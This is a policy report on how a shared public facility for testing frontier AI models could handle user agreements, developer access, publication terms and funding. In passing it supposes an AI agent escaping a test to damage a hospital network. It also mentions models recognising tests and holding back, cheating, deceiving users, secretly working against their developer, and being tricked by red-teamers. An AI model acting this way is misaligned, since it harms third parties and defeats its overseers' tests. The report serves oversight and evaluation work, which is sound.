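The Genesis Mission is a worse guide to relations with developers. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that large teams needed an industry partner to apply for one $293 million funding round, and that 11 partners have promised the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $200 million from OpenAI. One industry executive described companies as contributing now in the hope of later revenue (Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*).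 Requiring an industry partner may be a good way to speed up science, but a similar rule for evaluators would let developers exclude critics by refusing to partner with them.

### Where the standard agreements fail for AI evaluation

The non-proprietary agreement would easily cover many AI evaluations, but would be harder to use when the test questions, the model's answers or the model itself must stay private.

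The government's unlimited rights would cover the questions and transcripts, and the department contemplates making all such data public. Publishing the questions would spoil the test, and a transcript might contain a working attack. The laboratory can comment on a user's draft during the 14-day notice period but can't remove anything from it.

The developer's secrets are also at risk. The department's model contract has an optional clause that protects users' existing trade secrets for an agreed number of years. NERSC chose the alternative, under which users bring such data at their own risk and the government treats it like any other technical data, however it is marked. On a literal reading, a nonprofit that loaded an unreleased model onto NERSC's machines would be offering the government the right to publish its weights. The nonprofit doesn't own the weights, so it couldn't validly make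 that offer, and the developer would never allow it. Even the optional clause would protect only what existed before the project, not what the model wrote during the test.

Tests for weapons risks raise another problem because both of NERSC's agreements forbid using its systems to design or develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. A good answer to an evaluator's request for help with such a weapon could contain part of a design, even though the evaluator isn't trying to build one. The contract should exempt tests that the facility has approved in writing, and the facility should run them on separate machines.

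Users who pay to keep their work private avoid some of these problems, but they lose the help of the laboratory's experts, which is one of the main reasons to use a shared facility. A technician could start a cyber range for a proprietary user, because that is only operating equipment. But a biologist who marked a model's answers would be generating data, which Berkeley Lab's rule forbids.

NERSC's *Proprietary User Agreement* (2016) also requires users to confirm that none of their funding is federal. A university testing a secret model with a federal grant therefore could not get confidentiality by paying the fee. Users who qualify must remove their data before the agreement ends, because the government gets unlimited rights in most of what they leave behind, which could include a developer's model weights.

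The proprietary agreement is also weak on public safety. Users must share data needed to protect the laboratory's staff, but the contract does not require them to report serious dangers to the public. It lacks the non-proprietary agreement's ban on using the government's name in advertising, so a company might present a private test as official approval.

How much a user owes after an accident can depend on whether its agreement is proprietary or non-proprietary. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, and causes $5 million of damage to a hospital's network. The hospital sues the laboratory. A non-proprietary user who had taken proper care would owe the laboratory nothing under the agreement's general liability clause. A proprietary user could owe the full $5 million, since neither the laboratory nor the government was at fault. A large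 developer could probably pay, but the bill might bankrupt a small testing company.

Both agreements also give users little protection against the host's decisions. The laboratory alone decides scheduling and can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. NERSC's decisions on proposals are final, and it can end access immediately if it determines, at its sole discretion, that a user has broken its policies. Neither agreement would therefore give an evaluator control of its infrastructure in Adan and colleagues' sense.

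### Is a third form needed?

The department already has a model for a different mix of terms, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Open Data User Agreement* (2009). Under it, users pay the full cost, and the government gets unlimited rights in the data but no general licence to the users' inventions. This agreement and the two standard ones cover free use with open data and paid use with either open or private data. None of the three offers free use with results that stay private for a time, which many independent evaluators need.

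A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) could fill the gap, and there is a reasonable case for relying on one. It allows joint work with staff and protects trade secrets, and a facility could prepare a standard version before it receives any models. Another kind of agreement would add paperwork and disputes over which one applies.

But the protection in NETL's model covers only commercial information. If a university discovers how to make a model explain a pathogen, the finding may be dangerous without being anyone's trade secret. CRADAs are also meant to develop technology that the partners can use, a purpose that doesn't particularly call for making an evaluator publish unwelcome results. A shared facility that expects many such tests should have a third form of agreement, and use a standard CRADA until that form is ready.

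The third form would need a firm legal basis. The laws on the department's technical data normally forbid a laboratory to keep its results private, and the department justified the exception for proprietary users on the grounds that they pay. For users who don't pay, it could use its CRADA powers to protect trade secrets, as the Genesis Mission's bridge agreements suggest. Dangerous findings with no commercial value might fall under existing rules for classified or export-controlled information. If they don't, Congress would have to create an exemption. H.R. 9363's confidentiality clause wouldn't cover evaluators' findings, because it protects only what developers supply.

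The main terms could be as follows:

1. **Cost and staff.** The user pays nothing for an approved test in the public interest. Facility staff may help design it, run it and mark the answers, but the user decides what to conclude.
2. **Deadline.** The user has the same deadline as the facility has for its own reports: 60 days after testing or the day of release, whichever is later. If the developer hasn't released the model after six months, the user publishes anyway and may leave out its name.
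3. **Review.** The facility and the developer have 21 days to comment on a draft. They can ask the user to remove only what the facility may leave out of its own reports, such as classified information and genuine trade secrets. If they don't reply in time, the user may publish.
4. **Disputes.** The user publishes the rest of the report on time, marking where it has left something out. The appeals panel decides within 30 days whether to restore the missing passage.
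5. **Security flaws.** The user holds back details of an unfixed flaw for up to 90 days after telling the developer. The panel may allow one extension of 45 days.
6. **Grave dangers.** Anyone who finds evidence that a model could help cause mass casualties tells the responsible government office within 24 hours, whatever the publication date.
7. **Data.** The user owns its questions, graders and logs, and the developer keeps all its rights in the model. The government may use the test privately to check or repeat the result, but may not publish the questions. Nobody gains rights in files left on the machines.
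8. **Inventions and software.** The user owns any new tools. The government gets a free licence to use them and to let other users of the facility run them there.
9. **Liability.** Each side is responsible for its own negligence. The user's share has a limit, perhaps $1 million covered by insurance, except for deliberate misconduct. The agreement also says who will deal with claims from outsiders.
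10. **Ending access.** The facility may stop a dangerous test at once. Otherwise the rules already proposed for outside users on suspension, appeals and reruns apply.
11. **Advertising.** Nobody may present a result as government approval of a model.

Delayed publication is the part of the agreement most open to abuse, since a developer could call any embarrassing result a trade secret. The deadlines limit the harm because an objection can delay one passage but not the whole report. The deadlines may also deter some developers who would rather a critical report never appeared. If so, the facility should evaluate fewer models rather than let developers veto publication.

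Developers may find the six-month rule the hardest to accept, since a company that abandons a model has some reason to object to a public report on it. But without the rule, a developer could keep a report private indefinitely by delaying the model's release or selling a slightly different version under a new name.

### Three cases

**A university studies deception in an open-weight model.** The team downloads a model and gives it tasks in which lying to the user would help it succeed. The team then retrains copies to see whether lying becomes more common. They plan to publish everything and would like help from the laboratory's AI researchers.

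The standard non-proprietary agreement suits this project. The university may already have signed it, in which case the team needs only an approved proposal. NERSC's version exempts licensed outside software, including open-source software that users haven't modified, from the government's unlimited rights. The retrained copies would probably lose the exemption, but that matters little because the team wants to publish them.

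Before it starts, the team should check whether a federal grant pays for the work, because the grant's terms on patents and data would override any conflicting terms in NERSC's agreement. It should also ask for the third form if it wants to keep some questions secret for testing future models, because the standard agreement would let the government publish them.

Suppose a developer lends a nonprofit an unreleased model for 30 days. The nonprofit wants to find out whether the model can help untrained people make a biological weapon. A charity is paying for the nonprofit's staff. The nonprofit has written its own questions but needs the facility's biologists to help mark the answers.

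Neither standard user agreement works. The non-proprietary one would expose the model and its answers, and the proprietary one would rule out the biologists' help. In a strategic partnership project, the laboratory would do the testing with the nonprofit as its customer, so the evaluation might be sound but it would be the laboratory's, not the nonprofit's.

The nonprofit needs the third form. Until it exists, the facility could use a standard CRADA, under which the nonprofit would contribute its staff and questions. The two should sign it before the loan begins and add the terms above on review, security flaws and grave dangers. The facility's lawyers would have to confirm that the facility can protect dangerous answers that aren't trade secrets. The nonprofit needs the developer's consent to all of this, so its contract with the developer must allow it to publish on the same timetable.

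Running the model on the developer's machines would avoid some of the difficulty, because the facility would never hold the weights. But the facility would still receive the answers, which would need the same protection.

**A company tests its own model.** A company wants to know whether its unreleased model can break into a hardened network. Its engineers will run the test, and it wants to keep the results private while it works on the model's safeguards.

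The proprietary agreement is right because the company can afford the full cost and doesn't need to do research with the staff. The facility's technicians may operate the network. The facility should add the duty to report grave dangers and the ban on advertising to the agreement. Before the agreement ends, the facility should confirm that the company has deleted its model and data.

If the company wanted the facility's experts to design the attacks and judge the results, it should use a strategic partnership project. The laboratory would do the work, and the company could keep marked data private. A CRADA would make sense only if the laboratory had its own reason to study the problem, such as developing a better way to detect AI intruders. The company should not get the third form for a private test, because the public would be paying for product development.

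If a company wants to tell customers that its model passed, it should have to publish the non-proprietary report it gave the facility, with the number of attempts and failures and the usual statement that it paid for the test.

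## Getting AI developers to supply their models

A shared facility could have chips, staff and vetted users but no frontier AI systems to test, because most people who want to test these systems don't own them. The developer can refuse to supply a system, supply a weaker version, or insist on approving the report. By contrast, physicists who win time on a particle accelerator usually bring the samples they want to study, and aircraft companies brought their own prototypes to NASA's wind tunnels.

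Anyone can download an open-weight model, but most of the strongest models are closed. To test those, the facility needs either the developer's agreement or a law that requires the developer to cooperate.

### Five levels of access

Access to a model can mean anything from a customer account with its developer to a desk inside the developer's offices. An evaluator might want access, for example, to find out whether the model can break into a bank's network.

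The lowest level of access is the public interface, the product that customers use. An evaluator can use it to test what the model does for ordinary users and how easily someone can get past its safeguards with prompts. But if the model refuses to attack the network, the evaluator can't tell whether it is able to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on this level of access.

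At the next level, the developer reduces or removes the safeguards, as with the OpenAI models in the Zero Energy test. The evaluator can then measure the skill itself. Comparing this version with the ordinary one also shows how much the safeguards achieve, if the two are otherwise the same. The evaluator usually has to take the developer's word that they are.

The third level is the model's internal reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help explain why a model failed to break in, such as whether it lacked the skill or recognised the test and held back. The text can also reveal cheating, although a model's written steps don't always match what produced its answer.

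An evaluator that has a model's weights can retrain the model to see whether hidden skills emerge, and can study its internal calculations. The evaluator can also rerun the same model years later, because the developer can no longer change or withdraw it. Developers of closed models are reluctant to hand over weights because anyone who stole them would have the whole product. These developers can offer some of the same benefits by letting evaluators retrain or inspect the model on the developer's own machines.

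Evaluators with access to company records can learn things they couldn't learn by testing the model. Training data may show whether the model had already seen their test questions, and monitoring logs may show whether it attacked real networks during development. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give this kind of access to four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the access includes source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

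Records matter more as developers make greater use of their own models. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself, a view it sets out in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). A test in the last month before release would come too late to prevent harm the model had already done inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much an auditor can see. The first is the best practice of early 2026. They recommend the second, in which an auditor sees more private information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. OpenAI's November agreements seem to go some way towards the second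 level, though each evaluator has a specific assignment and none is auditing the whole company.

A shared facility doesn't need the deepest access for every test. An agency choosing a chatbot can use the public interface. For pre-release tests of dangerous skills, the facility should normally request the model both with and without safeguards, and its full reasoning text. It should ask for retraining or company records when a particular question requires them, because a developer is more likely to grant a request that comes with a reason.

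### The voluntary agreements

The American government's first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with both companies, which were to give it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

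By May 2026 the center had renegotiated those agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the renegotiation reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but didn't say which terms had changed. But the two announcements suggest a change of emphasis. The earlier one is mostly about safety research, while the later one concentrates on national security, adds international competition as a subject of study, and doesn't mention Britain.

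The center's 40 or so evaluations by that month show that developers will cooperate without a law, but outsiders can't tell how much the developers promised. Brundage and colleagues say developers usually grant private access through individually written contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include other frontier developers.

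### Executive Order 14409 and its trusted partners

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a second voluntary route, limited to hacking. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests, for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

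Second, the agencies must design a framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, which may be well before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January. A university that counted as a trusted partner could get access in March, but other universities would have to wait until April. The government presumably also needs to run some tests to decide whether the model is covered, and the order doesn't specify whether these use up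 part of the 30 days.

The order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology. The Commerce Department's own agreements would still allow a test, but nothing in the order would alert the agencies to the model.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, says developers have little ability to challenge a designation when the record is classified and no standard is defined. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

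The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the following Tuesday, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

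There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret. A developer that knew exactly how the NSA measured hacking ability could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which skills American agencies worry about most.

That argument doesn't cover the choice of trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order sets no criteria for them, so nobody can properly judge whether an organisation qualifies. It wants NIST to publish criteria based on function, after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Requiring partners to protect a power grid and keep the model on secure machines, for example, would reveal nothing about the secret tests.

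The missing criteria for choosing partners matter a great deal to a shared facility. Under the order, partners should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which describes a bank or an electricity company better than a university that wants to publish. An evaluator might qualify under "secure innovation", but it can't know how to apply. A developer also helps choose the partners, so it could quietly keep out its critics. The government should publish criteria that include a category for independent evaluators, and give reasons when it turns one down.

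### Washington and the UK's access

A government can also interfere with a developer's supply of models to another country's testers. UK AISI had routinely tested models before release through its relationships with developers. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but noted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

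On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official who told Politico that this was already the policy for every new frontier model. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, and OpenAI declined to comment.

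Both companies had launched the models by then, so UK AISI could presumably have bought access like any other customer. But it had lost the chance to test them before release, and probably access to the versions with reduced safeguards.

The official said the American government wanted to go first to make sure that US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws in government networks, the people who run those networks would want time to repair them. But making every ally wait uses up the few weeks in which a finding could still change the release, even when the ally wants to test something unrelated to network security.

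On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had withdrawn the request, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It may have lasted longer, since Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared, and LBC attributes that model's absence to the White House request.

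The institute resumed its work and by December had published results on three OpenAI models. But the White House had interrupted the world's best-funded testing institute with a request that no law required the companies to obey. A facility outside the developer's home country therefore has to plan for possible refusals by both the developer and its government. The facility can't overrule a foreign government, but it can require the developer to disclose promptly any request to withhold a model.

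### The compulsory route

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of compulsory access. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

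The Commission has only been able to impose these fines since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how well they work. They also enforce rules on models in the European market, so they might not get the Commission access to a model before release. A developer could delay its European launch and sell the model elsewhere first.

The US has nothing similar. Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the security company Black Duck, says existing national-security laws offer no obvious basis for forcing developers to submit models, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. His view is not a court ruling, but it is consistent with the executive order's ban on compulsory licensing. The same article notes that China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023.

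American developers still have reasons to fear refusing to supply their models. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that the government can stop a model's sale even though it may be unable to demand the model itself. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer that volunteers a model soon after a competitor has lost its customers may feel it has little choice.

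Several proposals would legally require testing. The Congressional Research Service names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security tests of frontier models. The civil rights bill's title suggests that it addresses discrimination more than hacking or weapons.

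Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November, proposing independent safety testing, government authority to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, considers these proposals too weak.

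Passing any such law will be difficult even with Democrats in control of Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. They would need four votes from outside the party to overcome a Senate filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports, might win that many votes, and that Congress could attach some provisions to bills it has to pass anyway.

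### Which route a facility should rely on

Voluntary access is quicker to arrange than access required by law, and it can give evaluators more to work with. A willing developer may supply an engineer who explains why a run failed, or an early checkpoint that no statute covers. The parties can also change their agreement when a new kind of model appears, whereas a legislature might take years to update a definition. UK AISI prefers the voluntary approach for now and says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

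Voluntary access leaves gaps. The Congressional Research Service lists three in the executive order: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Voluntary access also weakens the evaluator's independence, because a facility that publishes a damaging report may need the same company's next model a few months later.

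A legal duty to supply models for testing would cover developers that refuse to do so voluntarily. It would also be fairer to those that cooperate, because a rival could no longer skip the tests and release first. Evaluators would also have less reason to soften their reports to keep developers' cooperation.

The main drawback of compulsory testing is that companies may supply only what the law demands and have lawyers check each request. A power to block releases also carries risks, since an administration could use it to punish a company it was quarrelling with. Lawmakers can make testing compulsory without that power, and should decide separately whether to grant it.

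The best arrangement would probably combine a law with agreements. The law would require every developer above a public threshold to provide a minimum level of access, such as 30 days with a version of the model that has reduced safeguards, and agreements would cover any deeper access. The minimum should apply before a developer releases the model to anyone outside the company, so that it can't avoid the requirement by calling its first customers partners.

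Until a law requires developers to provide access to their models, governments can use their own spending to obtain it. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public procurement. A government that buys AI for dozens of agencies could make access for the shared facility a condition of sale, so that developers would be bound by contract rather than a voluntary promise. This wouldn't affect developers that don't sell to the government, but the largest American ones generally want to.

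International pledges are weaker. In November, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. A facility could still cite the pledge if a signatory refused to supply a model.

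### Does access for the host cover other users?

When a developer lends a model to a government office, its permission usually covers only that office, unless the agreement includes others. The host's own rules may admit a university to the facility, but they can't extend the developer's permission to that university. Existing arrangements differ in whom they admit.

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Can others join? | Publication |
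|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements of August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Feedback planned with the UK institute | No provision for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service |
| US agreements of May 2026 | The US center | Evaluators from across government; NIST's announcement mentions no universities or nonprofits | Not stated |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, for up to 30 days | Trusted partners that the government and developer choose together | Subject to nondisclosure requirements |
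| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | Subject to the Act's confidentiality rules |
| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Four named evaluators | OpenAI plans to work with more | Reports planned; OpenAI's power over them not stated |

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) correctly reads the executive order as allowing these trusted partners access as well as federal agencies. However, the partners get the model after the government does and under separate arrangements. An outside user isn't entitled to share the government's 30 days of access just because it works in a government building.

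A developer's agreement to admit "government evaluators" may not cover even the shared facility's own staff. If a contractor runs the laboratory, its biologists work for the contractor, not the government, and the developer could object to them. The agreement should therefore name the operator and its staff.

Developers have good reasons to limit how many people can use their models. Each new user could leak information about a model's abilities or later work for a competitor. The Congressional Research Service also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. But if only the host may use a model, the facility isn't really shared, and outsiders lose their best chance to catch the host's mistakes before release.

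Some of this conflict would go away if some outsiders could run tests without using the model themselves. A university could submit its questions and grader for the facility's staff to run, then receive the scores and the transcripts it is cleared to see. This would suit a fixed set of questions in Kiswahili, but it would work badly for red teaming, where the tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next. Some outsiders would therefore still need direct access.

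### A draft clause for the agreement with developers

The facility should agree the following terms with each developer before any model arrives. The terms on publication match those already proposed for outside users, so that users don't make conflicting promises to the facility and the developer.

1. **Who may test.** The developer grants access to the facility, its operator's staff and its approved users. An approved user has passed the facility's vetting and signed its user agreement. It may come from another agency, a university, a nonprofit or a company. A foreign body also needs the host government's approval.
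2. **What they receive.** Approved users may work with the same versions as the facility's staff, at the level of access their project needs. They may not copy the weights.
3. **Objections.** The facility sends the developer a list of users and their general subjects at least ten working days before a loan begins. The developer has three working days to object. It may do so only because a user works for or owns shares in a competitor, has broken security rules, or can't legally receive the model. Past criticism of the developer is not a reason.
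4. **While an objection is open.** The facility decides within two working days, and either side may go to the appeals panel. Until the matter is settled, the facility's staff run the user's tests on its behalf.
5. **The right model.** The developer states in writing how the test version differs from the one it plans to sell, and reports any later changes. If it replaces the model during the loan, the testing period starts again. After release, the facility may repeat a sample of the tests on the public version.
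6. **Users' questions.** If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer may not train on the questions or answers. It may read them only to deal with a security emergency, and must tell the facility when it does.
7. **No veto over publication.** The developer has 21 days to correct factual errors in a draft and reply to it. It may ask the user to remove only what the facility may leave out of its own reports, such as genuine trade secrets. A score, a failure rate or the fact that a test took place is never a trade secret. If the developer doesn't answer in time, the user may publish.
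8. **The user's own right to publish.** Each user may publish its own findings under its user agreement, whether or not the facility publishes anything.
9. **Requests from governments.** If any government asks the developer to delay or withhold a model, the developer tells the facility within one working day, unless the law forbids it. The facility may announce that it has lost access.
10. **Leaving.** The developer may end the agreement with 90 days' notice, but not during a loan. Users keep their results and their right to publish, and may rerun disputed tests for a year after their projects end.

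The seventh term lets developers comment without giving them control. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct facts but no undue influence over the conclusions. They would also let auditors publish a shortened report and send the full one to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. The facility could do the same when it has to keep passages private.

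The eighth term is included because the host itself may not publish. The Associated Press reported that the American center has stopped publishing its research. If outside users could have published only through the center, their findings would have stayed private too.

A developer might accept these terms in return for a single contract covering every user, instead of one with each university. It would also learn about flaws before its customers did. OpenAI's November agreements show that a large developer will admit several outside groups to its own systems, and some of those groups will publish their findings. But OpenAI chose the groups itself, and letting a public body choose them would be a bigger concession. OpenAI also says that the main audience for Goodfire's work is its own researchers.

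If a developer rejects the first term, the facility shouldn't necessarily turn the model away, because a test by the host alone is better than no test. But it should at least insist on the right to run outsiders' questions for them and let them publish the scores. It should also keep a public list of which developers have signed the full clause, which have accepted only the minimum and which have refused, so that agencies choosing between two products could take that into account.

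## Funding the facility and charging its users

The facility pays most of the cost of testing a model even when the developer lends it for free. It has to keep staff, machines and test environments ready between loans because it can't hire biologists or build a cyber range in 30 days. It therefore needs steady funding, preferably from sources that won't withdraw it over a report they dislike.

### What the facility has to pay for

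Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. When a closed model runs on the developer's machines, the facility pays for tokens, and a single test can be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy used about $50 of tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens.

Finding the limit of a model's ability costs more, because scores may keep rising past the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, a dozen attempts with a billion tokens each would cost about $27,600. A national institute could easily afford that, but a university group might not be able to, especially if it wanted to compare several models.

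The facility runs open-weight models, and any closed models whose weights it holds, on its own chips. It pays for those chips whether or not anyone uses them, so they are mostly a fixed cost.

The cost of premises depends on the test. UK AISI does some of its red teaming in a government building on Parliament Square. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Classified tests and stored model weights need a much more heavily guarded site, which accounts for much of the set-up time in the CAISI+ plan. A facility can save money by using its guarded site only for work that needs it.

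Staff are expensive because the facility competes for them with AI companies. Some of UK AISI's staff, for example, used to work at OpenAI and Google. If a specialist costs an average of $250,000 a year, including pension, office and management, 48 specialists cost $12 million a year.

### Test environments that wear out

Institutions can easily underestimate the cost of test environments, which may need replacing much sooner than buildings. AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build and lasted for one round of tests. The work included modelling likely attacks on the network, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Engadget reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but two did so on its first use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026).

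UK AISI hasn't said how much the range cost to build. If twelve people worked on it at the salary assumed above, the labour cost $1.25 million. The two Astra models made 24 attempts between them, so construction would have cost about $52,000 per attempt, compared with a few hundred dollars for the tokens. If evaluators had used the same range for 20 models, with 12 attempts each, construction would have cost about $5,200 per attempt.

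A range is still useful after one model has solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so evaluators can still use the range to test whether a weaker or cheaper model has caught up. They can also use it to measure progress among models that succeed. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 64% less time and cost 61% less than the median GPT-6 Astra run. But they can no longer use the range to find out whether any model can get through at all, which is what UK AISI built it to test.

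Revising an existing cyber range should be cheaper than building a new one. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger network isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. According to Help Net Security, the builders could also add a security team that responds to intrusions, and could turn on the Windows protection that worked poorly with their set-up if they can find a way to run it. Unlike a fixed defence built into the simulation, a security team would cost money every time someone used the range.

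A team of twelve building ranges continuously would cost $3 million and finish about two new ones a year. That is nearly a third of CAISSI's budget, spent on a single kind of risk. A facility should therefore plan to replace or revise its main environments every year, and count any that last longer as a saving.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives an economic argument for funding this work publicly. In its model, a test score equals the system's true quality plus systematic bias and random noise. The noise is divided by the test's validity, so halving the validity quadruples the variance of the noise.

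A test's validity depends on its individual tasks. A task distinguishes the best models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do, because they all pass an easy task and all fail an impossible one. Leaks also reduce a task's value. If developers already know 40% of what makes a task hard, it keeps 60% of its power to tell models apart. In Zero Energy's case, better models are a more likely cause than a leak because UK AISI had not used the range before, although its outside partners knew the design.

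The model also explains why private testers would spend too little. A good test helps governments, customers and rival developers, but its owner can collect only part of that value. Suppose a new range would cost $2 million and be worth a total of $5 million to those who relied on its results. If the owner could collect only 30% of that value, or $1.5 million, it would not build the range. A public facility funded entirely by user fees would have the same problem.

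That part of the argument is convincing because it assumes only that the owner can't collect everything. The claim that replacement costs rise faster and faster as models improve is weaker, because Esposito and Zhang assume it rather than derive it. Their evidence that the necessary experts are scarce comes from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. AI tools may also make ranges cheaper to build. Esposito and Zhang still seem right to recommend sustained public investment, but a government can't use their model to decide how much to spend.

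### What governments spend now

CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each, leaving nothing for computing or test environments. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A developer may have good reasons to want a better government tester, but a facility shouldn't need the companies it tests to lobby for its budget.

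UK AISI had £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. DSIT (2025), the British science department, planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years to maintain its current operations. That was a 9% cut before inflation.

In October 2026 the government changed course and announced an additional £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor included the money in his Budget. The Treasury's statement doesn't give the number of years the money covers, but if the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have £100 million a year. The Associated Press figure of about eight times CAISSI's budget fits the planned £60 million, so it probably leaves out the increase.

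### Where the money could come from

A facility could combine money from taxpayers, users, developers and donors. These sources differ in how reliable they are and in who gains influence over the facility by paying.

| Source | Stability | Independence from ministers | Independence from developers | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriations | Good with a multi-year commitment, weak if renewed annually | Weak | Good | Staff, premises and tests in the public interest |
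| User charges | Weak, because demand can fall quickly | Good if the facility keeps the money | Weak if a few developers buy most of the time | Private tests |
| Levy on developers | Good once it is law | Moderate, since the legislature has to renew it | Good if a formula sets each bill | Replacing test environments |
| Philanthropy | Good until the grant ends | Good | Depends on the donor's interests | Starting up and testing neglected risks |
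| Developers' model credits | Weak if the developer can withdraw them | Good | Weak | Running the donor's own models |

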